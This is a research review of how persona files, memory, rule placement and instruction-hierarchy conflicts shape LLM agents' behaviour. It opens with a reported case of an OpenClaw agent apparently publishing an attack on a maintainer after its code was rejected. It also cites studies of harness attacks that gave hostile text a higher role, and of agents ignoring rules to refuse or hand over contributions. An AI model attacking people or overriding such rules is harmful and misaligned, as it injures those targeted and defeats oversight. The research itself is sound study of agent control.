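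The code request, the posts and the apology are public. Much of the rest comes from an anonymous operator whose account nobody can verify. A post on the agent's blog contains the same persona text, except for several lines missing at the end, but the operator could have written that post too.

Shambaugh, who was well informed but also the target of the attack, estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote it on its own. The code request, the attack and the apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have written them by hand. Shambaugh gives a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent at all.

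Even if the agent acted alone, the persona file is not the only possible cause. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me", which removed a human check more directly than anything in SOUL.md.

The operator also switched between models from several providers, and Shambaugh does not identify which one wrote the attack. Whether a persona has any effect can depend on the model. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) reports that a librarian persona stopped Claude Opus from writing code in a fifth of cases but had practically no effect on GPT-5.5.

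It is also unclear who wrote the file. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech first appeared. Shambaugh thinks the misspelled lines look human and many of the others look like AI writing. Several lines, including those on brevity and swearing, closely match a sample prompt in OpenClaw's personality guide, but which came first is unclear.

Shambaugh was most struck by how ordinary the file was. It is in plain English and uses none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training, so a check for malicious instructions would probably have passed it. Showing that its wording caused the attack would require putting the same model through the same refusal many times, with and without the suspect lines, and no study found so far has done this.

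### Personality, model and rules compared

Wilson and colleagues ran a broader experiment with 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that resembles Reddit. Each agent had about 400 sessions over one week. One agent kept all the default settings. Four received a different SOUL.md, four a different model, and four different operating rules in AGENTS.md. The table gives the range within each group:

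| What the researchers changed | Words per post or comment | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92 | 10.8 | 8 |
| SOUL.md | 9–261 | 3.2–32.7 | 4–9 |
| Model | 96–216 | 13.6–20.2 | 1–6 |
| AGENTS.md | 66–93 | 4.8–7.0 | 4–11 |

Oracle, whose persona prefers one precise sentence to a paragraph, wrote the shortest posts. Explainer, whose persona believes every question deserves a complete answer, wrote the longest. Contrarian, whose persona file is built around disagreement, disagreed most.

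Wilson and colleagues call personality the dominant influence, but the comparison depends on how large a change they made in each group. They chose personas that differed as much as possible, and some of the files included explicit instructions about length. A milder set of personas could have mattered less than the choice of model. The agents in the SOUL.md group, like the default agent, also received a reminder in every session to engage according to their persona.

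Each condition had only one agent, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Ghost, which kept no memory between sessions, was told to be cautious about joining new communities but posted in 11 of them, more than any other agent. Sentinel was given the same warning but kept its memory, and it posted in four. The researchers suggest that an agent without memory does not form habits, but a comparison of two agents is not enough to establish that.

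All these measures describe how agents write and participate. For example, Contrarian's file forbade personal attacks, and counting words like "but" and "however" would not have shown whether the agent obeyed that rule.

### Irrelevant identities

*From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2025) measured task success instead. The study gave agents 23 identities defined by gender, race or origin, religion, or profession, none of them relevant to the tasks. Before each task, the agent received a short exchange in which a user assigned the identity and the model agreed to help.

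The largest losses were in a card game. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 78.2% to 59.1% when its persona was "from America". DeepSeek-V3's fell from 71.2% to 45.0% when its persona was "from Africa", and Qwen3-235B's fell from 61.7% to 37.9% when its persona was "White". Scores for shell commands and database queries usually changed by only 2 to 5 points. Some scores rose. DeepSeek-V3 gained 4 to 6 points on household tasks with five of the six racial and geographic identities.

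Cao and colleagues attribute the changes to stereotypes that the models learned in training. The opening exchange could be a simpler cause of some of them, because the baseline runs didn't have one. In the card game, 17 of the 18 combinations of a model with a racial or geographic identity scored below the baseline, as we would expect if the exchange itself lowered scores somewhat. Runs with a neutral identity in the same format would have separated the effect of the exchange from the effect of the identity.

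The exchange does not easily explain the differences between identities, though, because DeepSeek-V3 scored 77.0% as "White" and 45.0% as "from Africa" after nearly identical exchanges. Luz de Araujo and colleagues similarly found that names and favourite colours can change a model's answers. All three models are much older than the strongest current ones.

### Personas that describe actions

A persona has more predictable effects when it describes what the agent will do. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) used eight personas ranging from risk-averse to risk-seeking. Each stated an attitude to risk and how the agent intended to act when a choice was risky. None mentioned the 120-round foraging game the agents then played. With 50 agents per persona, risk-taking in the game closely matched how risk-seeking the persona was (rank correlation 0.94).

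Personas can also affect safety. *The Shadow Self* (2026) compared personas such as "meticulous" and "risk-averse" with others such as "self-first" and "risk-tolerant". None of them expressed a harmful aim. On one measure of misaligned behaviour, the average rate was 17.6% for the first group and 21.8% for the second. The gap between the risk-averse and risk-tolerant personas was 8.75 percentage points.

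Still, the situation can matter more than the persona. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites a study in which the story around a task explained several times more of the variation in behaviour than the persona did. The persona effects that carried over between stories came from descriptions whose words corresponded to actions.

Agents with the same persona can still behave quite differently. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours with no assigned goal. All had the same starting conditions and the same SOUL.md, which described them as curious and easily bored. Agents built towers, climbed hills and staged simple sports, but one never stepped onto a raised platform and spent most of its time laying out patterns on the ground.

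### Swapping personas and memories

A long-running agent also accumulates notes, which can influence it as much as its persona. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, tested this by swapping the two. They simulated a society of 50 agents that chatted on three platforms. Each agent had a fixed persona and a memory it wrote itself. In one run, they added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona.

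The researchers saved copies of the agents, swapped either the personas or the memories of the authoritarian agent and an ordinary one, and gave the copies a set of personality tests. Across 20 such pairs, either swap moved the recipient's test results about 60% of the way towards the donor's. Swapping memories had a slightly larger effect than swapping personas.

Test answers are not conduct, so Alisch and colleagues also restarted the society after some swaps. They measured how far each agent's behaviour $x$ moved towards the donor's:

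$$\text{donor likeness} = \frac{x_{\text{after swap}} - x_{\text{own}}}{x_{\text{donor}} - x_{\text{own}}}$$

Here $x_{\text{own}}$ and $x_{\text{donor}}$ come from runs without a swap. A value of 0 means the agent behaved as it would have without the swap, and 1 means it behaved like the donor. The value for the share of private messages among all messages and posts averaged 0.93 in agents with another agent's memory, but only 0.13 in agents with another agent's persona. Both kinds of swap changed how active the agents were.

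The live test covered only six swaps between two pairs of agents. The memory swaps also included the conversation history, which a model tends to continue, so the notes alone may have had less influence. Memory also depends partly on the persona, because an agent with that persona chose what to write down.

Editing SOUL.md after an agent misbehaves may not undo the behaviour. In a small experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026), an agent built up memory under a persona that favoured quick, decisive action. The researcher then restored its original, careful persona but kept the memory, and the agent did not go back to behaving as it had at the start.

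An agent's character can also shift without any edit to its persona file. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially from their usual assistant persona. Compacting the conversation did not reliably reverse the drift. But the models were continuing transcripts of another agent's work, so it is unknown whether their own sessions would have the same effect.

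### Countable rules and dispositions

Few developers check whether a deployed agent has the character they asked for. In their 2027 conference paper *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues checked this for a GPT-4o agent that helped young adults reflect on their careers. The agent had been used in two studies, with a different system prompt in each. Two people coded a sample of the conversations, and language models that matched their judgements then labelled all 17,930 turns.

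The researchers distinguish countable rules, which anyone can check from the output, from dispositional rules, which describe a manner:

| Instruction | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Countable | 72% of replies complied |
| Follow the scripted ending | Countable | 97–98% of sessions complied |
| Ask one question at a time | Countable | 39% of turns asked for several answers |
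| Get at least 15 responses per session | Countable | 7% of sessions reached 15 |
| Do not be overly agreeable | Dispositional | 52% of turns contained praise or reassurance |
| Ask gently challenging questions | Dispositional | 1.2% of turns contained a challenge |

Nepal and colleagues conclude that every rule the agent followed was countable, but the agent also broke two countable rules. Its compliance with the length limit fell from 82% early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn.

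The agent rarely challenged participants, even when its prompt asked for challenging questions. It did so in 1.1% of turns in the first study, whose prompt did not ask for them, and in 1.2% in the second, whose prompt did. The two human coders agreed less on what counted as a challenge than on any other category, but the rate would be low under most definitions.

The evidence on praise is less clear. The rate of praise fell from 84% in the first study to 52% in the second, where the prompt discouraged praise more firmly. The participants also changed between studies, so the wording may not have caused the drop. About 40% of the praise in the human-coded sample consisted of brief openers such as "Great". The second prompt also asked for a friendly, supportive tone, so the agent may have given some of the praise because it was following that instruction.

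Following a rule did not guarantee a good result. The scripts required participants to settle on a goal, a strategy and specific steps. When someone hesitated, the agent usually asked again. Participants who received more of these requests ended the second study with more doubt about their career plans, though their own indecision could have caused both the extra requests and the doubt. The amount of praise had no detectable link to any outcome.

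### Why some dispositions take hold

The agent studied by Nepal and colleagues almost never challenged anyone, while Wilson and colleagues' Contrarian agent used a disagreement phrase about once every three sentences. Part of this gap comes from how the two studies measured disagreement. The first counted a challenge only if the agent raised a doubt that the participant had not mentioned. The second counted words and phrases, and even its default agent scored 10.8%.

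The instructions also differed. Contrarian's whole file was about disagreement, and it specified actions, such as joining discussions with a strong consensus and explaining each objection. The career agent's prompt had only two words about disagreement, "gently challenging", among instructions to be warm and supportive. The career agent's task also favoured encouragement, whereas Contrarian was on a social network, where debate is normal. The two agents also ran on different models, and the librarian experiment suggests that this alone can determine whether a persona has an effect.

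Whether a rule is countable or dispositional therefore does not fully predict whether it will work. A disposition seems more likely to change what an agent does when its wording points to an action and neither the task nor the model's usual behaviour favours a different one. This is an inference from separate studies. A direct test would give one model the same disposition in three forms: a single phrase, a full persona and a countable rule.

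Nepal and colleagues suggest replacing "do not be overly agreeable" with a limit of one affirming clause per turn, and having a second model supply one counterpoint per session. They did not test either change, but a developer could see from the transcripts whether it was working. The same applies to Rathbun's file. An operator has to judge whether an agent is being "an asshole", but can check a log to see whether it asked before publishing, or use a hook to block the post until someone approves it.

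## How order, placement and the number of rules affect compliance

The position of a single simple rule in an instruction file of ordinary length has little measurable effect on whether an agent follows it. Compliance depends more on how many rules apply at once, how hard each one is to keep track of, how much the agent has already written, and which model it runs on.

### Why order can matter

A language model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that without this restriction, called the causal mask, a model could see the next token during training and would not have to predict it. When a question follows a long document in a prompt, the model therefore processes the document without the question. Putting the question first lets the model use it when processing every sentence of the document.

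Early text also has more chances to influence the output. At each layer of a model, information can stay at its token or move to a later one. With two layers and 1,000 tokens, information has 1,000 routes from the first token to the last, but only 101 from the 900th. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that extra layers strengthen this advantage. Signals that encode the distance between tokens can partly offset it by giving nearby tokens more weight. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) shows that such opposing forces often produce a U-shaped pattern, in which the middle of the input has the least influence.

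### The order of examples

Researchers first noticed the effect of order with the examples that users put in a prompt to show a model what to do. According to *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Zhao and colleagues reported in 2021 that reordering the examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. A year later, Lu and colleagues found that a poor order could reduce accuracy almost to the level of guessing.

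Li and colleagues gave 14 open models and GPT-5 nano ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across orders and 2.3 points across sets, so reordering the examples affected accuracy nearly as much as replacing them. The spread across orders implies a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of ten, far less than in the early reports. The best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than average on another, so developers cannot rely on one fixed order.

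### Position in a long input

In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues described a related weakness they called "lost in the middle". Models answered questions about a collection of documents best when the relevant document came first or last, and noticeably worse when it was in the middle.

Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, tested 15 models on a task in which every item matters. Each model saw lists of 2,000 short items, such as positive and negative sentences, and had to say which label was more common. One label always had 1,100 items and the other 900, so the order could not change the correct answer. For every model, accuracy was at least 40 points higher with the best of seven orders than with the worst, and for Llama 4 Maverick the gap was about 90 points. Models generally did best when the items with the more common label came first, and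 more than half did worst when those items were in the middle.

Each model had about 30 runs per order, and comparing the best and worst of seven orders exaggerates the gap, but chance alone would usually produce a gap of only about 20 points. The models' written reasoning suggests a simple cause, since in 72% of 222 traces that led to wrong answers, the model mainly discussed consecutive items from the start of the list and typically stopped within the first 200. Telling models to process every item did not reliably help.

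Results on long lists may not carry over to rules in an instruction file, because the model does not have to find a rule to answer a question or count it among thousands of similar items.

### One rule in different instruction files

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, directly tested whether a rule's position affects compliance. This is the 1,650-session experiment that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites. Claude Code, mostly with Sonnet 4.6, worked on five tasks in a small web project, with some runs in a larger one. The project's CLAUDE.md required Claude Code to begin the body of every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system.

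A program then checked 16,050 functions. In the runs without an instruction file, none of the 1,669 functions had the comment, so the agent evidently added it only because of the rule. McMillan varied four features of the files, with 50 runs per condition:

| Feature | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
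| Line of the rule in a 250-line file | 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two subfolder files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting instruction in AGENTS.md | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these features had a statistically significant effect. To tell a true absence of effect from an experiment too small to detect one, McMillan computed Bayes factors, which compare how well the two possibilities predict the data:

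$$\text{BF}_{10} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{effect})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{no effect})}$$

The factor was 0.096 for length and 0.053 for the contradicting instruction. This means the data were about 10 times as probable if length had no effect as if it had one, and about 19 times for the contradicting instruction. The exact values depend on how large an effect one expects in advance, but they stayed below 0.23 under every assumption McMillan tried. The calculation for length tested for a steady rise or fall, so it gives little evidence on whether medium-length files work slightly better than very short ones.

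The evidence is weaker for position and for the number of files, because neither has a supporting Bayes factor. Compliance was 5.9 points lower with the rule on the last line than on line 2. The margin of error is also 5.9 points, so the true loss could be almost 12 points, although McMillan argues that this margin rules out effects much larger than six. Rules near the top could still have a modest advantage.

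The file lengths McMillan tested cover most real projects. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found a median of 818 words in a project's agent instructions, and 90% of projects had 3,010 words or fewer. McMillan's 250-line file had roughly two to three thousand tokens, which is much shorter than the inputs in which researchers usually find the "lost in the middle" effect. The effect could still appear in a very large file.

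These results are evidence against Anthropic's warning that agents follow instructions less reliably as CLAUDE.md grows, but only for one easy rule. McMillan filled the longer files with typical project guidance and did not measure whether the agent followed any of it. The rule also had the same wording in every version. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) has since begun to test the effect of wording.

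### Compliance as the work gets longer

McMillan's clearest pattern was one that the study had not set out to test. With each further function the agent wrote in a session, the odds of compliance were on average 5.6% lower. A compliance rate of 70% corresponds to odds of 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. Ten functions later, the odds would be

$$2.33 \times 0.944^{10} \approx 1.31$$

which corresponds to a compliance rate of about 57%.

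The decline varied by task. The odds fell by about 17% per function when the agent built an analytics dashboard and by 4.5% when it reworked an existing sidebar, but they did not fall overall when it added a login system. In runs with at least one omission, the agent typically first left out the comment at the fourth function but still added it to 55% of later functions.

Compliance also varied with the kind of code. In the dashboard task, compliance in component files fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards, while page and layout files kept a high rate throughout. Because agents tend to write different kinds of functions at different stages, McMillan could not separate the effect of how far the agent had got from the effect of the kind of code, though the downward trend recurred in the larger project and with Claude Opus 4.6. The career agent studied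 by Nepal and colleagues also kept to its length limit less often as conversations went on.

Compliance varied more between tasks than between versions of the instruction files. It was 71.3% on the dashboard task and 45.1% on the sidebar task, a gap of 26.2 points, although the two had similar numbers of functions. McMillan calls this the largest gap, but a short task to build a button reached 84.4%, 39.3 points above the sidebar. The sidebar task was the only one that mainly changed existing code. That code had no `// @tracked` comments, and Zhu and colleagues found that agents tend to copy nearby code, so the existing functions may have led agents to leave the comments out. One task of this kind is not enough to establish that.

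A more capable model did not always comply more often. With the same files and tasks, Opus 4.6 added the comment to 54.9% of functions, while the smaller Sonnet 4.6 added it to 67.7%. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0% when it produced code, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code with a different reasoning setting, so the gain may not come from the model.

### Many rules at once

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, increased the number of rules that a model had to satisfy in one short essay. Five rules were always present: a range for the word count, an exact first word, an exact closing sentence, a fixed number of paragraphs and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. A program checked each reply, and the table shows the share that broke no rule at all:

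| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

All five models were already getting worse as the number of rules rose from 10 to 20. The two Qwen models fell below half in that range, and the other three did so between 20 and 40 rules. Writing the rules as a formatted list, plain lines, prose or a table did not prevent the drop.

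A model can score zero while following most of its rules, because small failure rates compound over many rules, as they do over the steps of an agent's run. If failures are independent, a model that follows each rule 95% of the time would follow all of 80 rules in less than 2% of its replies ($0.95^{80}$). In IFScale, an earlier test summarised in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), the best of 20 models still followed 68% of 500 instructions to include particular words.

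But compounding explains only part of the drop. Sonnet 5's score with 10 rules implies a success rate of about 99.4% per rule. At that rate, 77% of its replies would have been perfect with 40 rules, but only 23.8% were, which implies about 96.5% per rule. The model therefore followed each rule less reliably as the list grew, even though a larger share of the list consisted of simple rules about words. This supports the view that adding rules makes a model less likely to follow the others, at least when all of them apply to the same short text.

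### System prompt or user message

Eliav also tested whether it matters which message carries the rules. Half the runs had them in the system prompt, and the other half had them in the user message, just before the request for an essay, with the system prompt left empty. With 160 rules, moving them to the user message changed the share of individual rules followed as follows:

| Model | Change in points |
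|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.6 |
| Qwen 35B | +5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No clear difference |
| Qwen 27B | −1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −8.7 |

The rules came before the request in both arrangements, so their order is unlikely to explain these differences. The main change was the role attached to them. Companies differ in how they train their models on system and user messages, which may be why the effect's direction varies between models, but Eliav did not test the cause. The instruction hierarchy does not predict the gains for Haiku and Qwen 35B, and these rules did not conflict.

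The role also affected where the decline set in for two models. Eliav fitted a curve to the share of rules followed and estimated its turning point. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user message raised this point only slightly for Haiku, from about 98 rules to 104, but lowered it for Gemini Flash from about 82 to 46. With 80 rules, Gemini Flash also scored 11 to 15 points lower when the rules were in prose or a table instead of plain lines, and some of its replies contained fragments of rule-checking and no essay. Its results may therefore partly reflect a fault in how it handles its reasoning.

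The smaller effects are uncertain. At 160 rules, each placement had 80 replies per model, and the margins of error are calculated as if rule checks within a reply were independent. But one failed essay can break many rules at once, so the 1.8-point loss for Qwen 27B could easily be noise.

### Rules among other material

A model may also fail to apply a rule because its prompt contains so much else. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) examined 142 failed tasks by agents using three models. In airline customer service, broken company rules accounted for 21% of GPT-4.1's failures, 42% of GPT-4.1 mini's and 50% of o3's. The agents most often misapplied the policy on changing a booking, which depends on the time of purchase, the cabin and the customer's membership. They sometimes made forbidden changes or refused permitted ones.

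When Song and colleagues presented such rules in isolation, the models applied them correctly. Similarly, an agent that miscalculated an average during a task could calculate it reliably when its prompt contained only the list of numbers. The researchers attribute the errors to distraction by the system prompt, user instructions and earlier tool output. But they give no success rates for the isolated tests, and isolating a rule also removes the work of finding the right booking details and deciding that the rule applies. The errors could therefore come from the amount of text, the number of steps or both.

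They then moved some of this reasoning into the tools. The booking tool checked the policy before making a change, and a search for a customer's reservations also returned whether each one could be changed. Together with other improvements to the tools, this raised average success by 6.7 to 12.5 points, depending on the kind of work. But it did not clearly fix the rule violations. On 30 airline tasks with GPT-4.1, there were three both before and after the changes.

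### Why the results differ

A longer instruction file does not always give an agent more rules to satisfy at once. Much of the text in McMillan's files would have been irrelevant to the function the agent was writing, whereas every rule in Eliav's lists applied to the same essay.

Kutomanov measured these factors separately in an artificial task. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, had to copy meaningless text while replacing certain words according to a list of rules. From 642,430 replacements, a statistical model estimated the effect of each factor with the others held constant:

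- **Place in the list.** The first eight rules were about equally reliable. For rules 65 to 128, the odds of a correct replacement were about 63% lower than for the first rule.
- **Length of the list.** Each doubling of the number of rules lowered the odds by about 35%.
- **Progress through the answer.** In the later part of an answer, each doubling of the distance from its start lowered the odds by about 93%.

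The model also made more mistakes when the rules applied more often. With eight rules, it got about half the replacements right when the text had only eight different words, all of which needed replacing, and nearly all of them right when the text had 64 different words. The task is very different from software development, but the pattern fits both of the larger experiments. A rule's place in a short list hardly affects compliance, while a long answer and many rules applying at once reduce it much more.

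The difficulty of the rules also explains why two studies differed so much on how well models follow many rules at once. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 rules. The best model, GPT-5.5, followed all the rules less than half the time once there were seven, and 12 of the models fell below half with three rules or fewer. Eliav's rules were easier, and Sonnet 5 followed all ten of them in 94% of replies.

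Most of Eliav's rules concern single words, while many of Vasileva's, such as making each sentence longer than the last, require a model to keep track of its whole answer. In Vasileva's results, models followed a ban on one word 98% of the time when it was the only rule and 90% on average across all list lengths. For a rule setting an exact number of sentences, the rate fell from 100% to 54%. A rule's place in the list made almost no difference in these results either.

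When a rule's position in the prompt affects compliance, the direction of the effect depends on the model. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models, unlike Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, complied more with requirements that came later in the prompt. Advice to always put the most important rule first, or always last, will therefore be wrong for some models.

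In real projects, compliance depends heavily on the rule. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared instruction files with 6,541 commits by coding agents in 268 repositories. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but compliance split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and others they never followed.

Rules that require an agent to stop may be especially hard to follow. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), four agents sometimes obeyed open-source projects' rules to disclose the use of AI or verify their work, but none obeyed rules to refuse a contribution or hand it over to a person. The agents rarely opened the file containing the rules. Even when the researchers quoted the ban on contributions in the prompt, only GPT-5.5 ever refused, in at most 10% of runs.

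Repeating a rule during a long task may help more than moving it within a file. Kutomanov cites a 2024 test in which repeating all the formatting requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22.3 points in dialogues of up to 20 turns. McMillan recommends hooks that reinsert a rule during a session, but did not test them. Asking models to review and correct their own answers has had mixed results. In Vasileva's test of three models, it raised the share of answers that met every rule by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude Opus 4.7.

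## Which instruction wins when two conflict

AI companies train models to rank instructions by their source, but this ranking often doesn't determine which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. In open-weight models, the outcome also depends on the order of the instructions, whether they are in the same message, and the kind of task. The model's response seldom mentions that it didn't follow the other instruction.

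### The instruction hierarchy

An agent reads text from many people, some of whom have more authority over it than others. A shop that deploys a customer-service agent needs its refund policy to hold when a customer asks for an exception, and users don't want an agent to obey a stranger's command hidden in a web page. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy to deal with both problems. It ranks system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool output. The ranking applies only when instructions conflict, so a model should still do what a user asks if the system prompt allows it.

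Laddha and colleagues summarise how models are trained to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. Wallace and colleagues generated lower-ranking instructions that either agreed or conflicted with a higher-ranking one, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore those that conflicted. Later researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct behaviour. Training GPT-5 mini this way on the IH-Challenge dataset raised its average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%.

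Other tests, which Laddha and colleagues also summarise, found the ranking much less reliable:

- In IHEval (2025), the best open model resolved only 48% of conflicts correctly.
- In Control Illusion (2026), phrases such as "CEO requires" in a user message influenced models more than the system role did.
- IH-Benchmark (2026) covered 37 model variants. Those that reliably put the system prompt above the user did not necessarily resist conflicting instructions in tool output.
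- ManyIH (2026) used tags in the text to declare up to twelve ranks. The best of 13 models succeeded on 42.7% of tasks.

The hierarchy also depends on the harness giving each text the right role. In another study that Laddha and colleagues cite, attackers got low-ranking text assigned a higher role in six coding-agent harnesses. When the agents could run commands without restriction, the attackers achieved all 13 of their goals.

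Most of these tests cannot show why the ranking fails. A system prompt differs from a tool result in position, role and the wording that identifies it as a policy, and any of these could affect what the model does.

### Separating position, role and label

WhoWins, a benchmark that Laddha and colleagues released in October 2026, varies the position, role and label of instructions while keeping their text fixed. It has 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five instructions that no reply can satisfy together. The instructions concern which tool to call first, where to write a file, how to format the output, what order to take three steps in, or whether to refuse an action. Claude Opus 5 agents wrote the scenarios, and the researchers reviewed them. Programs score every reply.

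The instructions come from five sources. In one scenario, the task is to write the response of a web service's `/accounts` endpoint, and each source requires a different style for the field names:

| Source | Role | Required style | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's policy | System | camelCase | `accountId` |
| Repository configuration | System, same message | PascalCase | `AccountId` |
| User's request | User | kebab-case | `account-id` |
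| Result of reading a configuration file | Tool | SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE | `ACCOUNT_ID` |
| Saved note from an earlier session | User | snake_case | `account_id` |

The sources appear in the prompt in this order, with the task between the tool result and the saved note. All except the user's request have a label, such as "Operator policy for this deployment."

Under the instruction hierarchy, Qwen3-8B should not have followed the tool result. But it read the configuration again and then used the configuration's style, `ACCOUNT_ID`. The second reading put the same instruction at the end of the prompt, but one reply cannot show whether that was why the model followed it. The researchers therefore sent most combinations three times and changed the order and sources of the instructions.

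The experiments covered 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI gpt-oss families. The Qwen models ran both with and without reasoning, which made 26 configurations and produced 1,887,356 scored replies across all models. In the main experiment, each source supplied each option about equally often, so that a model's own preference, such as for snake_case, could not be mistaken for obedience to one source.

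Most of the results are shares of decided replies, in which the model clearly followed one source's instruction. These shares exclude replies that asked a question, gave two answers or did something else.

### First in a message, last in a conversation

To test the effect of message boundaries, the researchers put a user's instruction and a saved note either in the same message as the task or in separate messages before it. In the same message, the first of the two instructions won 72% to 95% of decided replies, depending on the configuration. In separate messages, it won 23% to 63%. The wording was the same in both layouts, so the message boundaries caused the difference.

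The families differed more when the instructions came in separate messages:

| Share of decided replies | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two instructions wins, same message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of two instructions wins, separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Later of two user, tool or memory messages wins | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |
| System-level policy wins against a later message | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63% and 76% |

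The later instruction's advantage also depends on where the task is placed. On Qwen 3, it was 17 to 29 points smaller when both instructions came before the task than when the later one came after it. Laddha and colleagues suggest that an instruction after the task may read as a correction.

An agent can therefore resolve the same contradiction differently depending on whether its harness joins two instruction files into one message, as Codex does, or sends them separately. Order may also have no visible effect. McMillan found that a contradicting instruction in a second file did not change how often Claude Code followed a simple rule.

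### System-level policies in Qwen and gpt-oss

In the main experiment, the operator's policy and the repository configuration always came first, in the system message (or the developer message on gpt-oss). They lost most conflicts with later messages on every Qwen model and won most on both gpt-oss models. Later messages usually win on Qwen, so order explains part of the losses there. But on Qwen 3, a system-level policy lost to later messages even more often than an early user, tool or memory message did, so the system role gave it no protection.

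OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritize system messages, then developer messages, then user messages, which may explain its better results. But the two model families also use different chat formats, and gpt-oss took no action in 18% to 23% of its replies, most often because it asked for missing content. If every undecided reply counts as not following the policy, the larger gpt-oss model followed it 51% of the time and the smaller one 35%, about the same as the best Qwen 3.5 result. When the researchers placed the instructions inside realistic text, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words, the policy's share on gpt-oss fell by another 15 to 30 points.

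To isolate the effect of the role, the researchers also sent the policy in a user message, with the same label and in the same position. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the policy won less often in the real system message than in the user message. The difference appeared in all 26 configurations and ranged from 6 to 49 points.

The drop does not show that the system role itself weakens a policy, because moving the policy there also puts it beside the tool definitions, which all three chat formats place in the system or developer message. Formatting tasks, which have no tools of their own, did not show the drop in any configuration. On gpt-oss, the real role raised the policy's share by 11 to 14 points in formatting tasks and by 19 to 26 in tasks about order and refusal.

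The developer role helped most clearly when the policy came last. On gpt-oss, a late developer message won 88% of decided replies, compared with 54% to 63% for the same text in a user message. Sending the policy last also helped on Qwen 3, by 20 to 48 points, but the policy won a majority in only three of ten configurations. Moving a policy to the end is risky as a general remedy, because a model that favours late text will also favour a late malicious instruction.

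Models tended to put users above tool results, as the hierarchy requires. The user's instruction won 53% to 79% of these conflicts. But even when there was no conflict, most models followed instructions in tool results less often than instructions from users, so some of the user's advantage may not come from ranking users higher.

Wan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Localize, Align*, looked for the part of a model that settles such conflicts. They gave two small models matched prompts with and without a conflict between system and user instructions, and compared how much each token drew on the others. The largest changes were around layers 19 to 23 in Qwen2.5-7B and 18 to 22 in Llama-3.1-8B, but these layers are not necessarily where the model chooses which instruction to follow.

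### Three or more instructions

An agent may have an instruction file, a skill, a saved note and a user's request in its prompt at once. Testing every pair of sources seems a natural way to predict what it will do, and it would work if each source had a fixed strength $w$. The chance that source $i$ wins among a set of sources $S$ would then be

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in S} w_j}$$

This is Luce's choice model. Laddha and colleagues show with an invented example why it can fail. Suppose that on each run a model has some order of preference among instructions A, B and C, and follows the highest one present. Two models might have these orders:

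| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders of preference | ABC 50%, BAC 20%, CBA 30% | ABC 20%, BAC 50%, CAB 30% |
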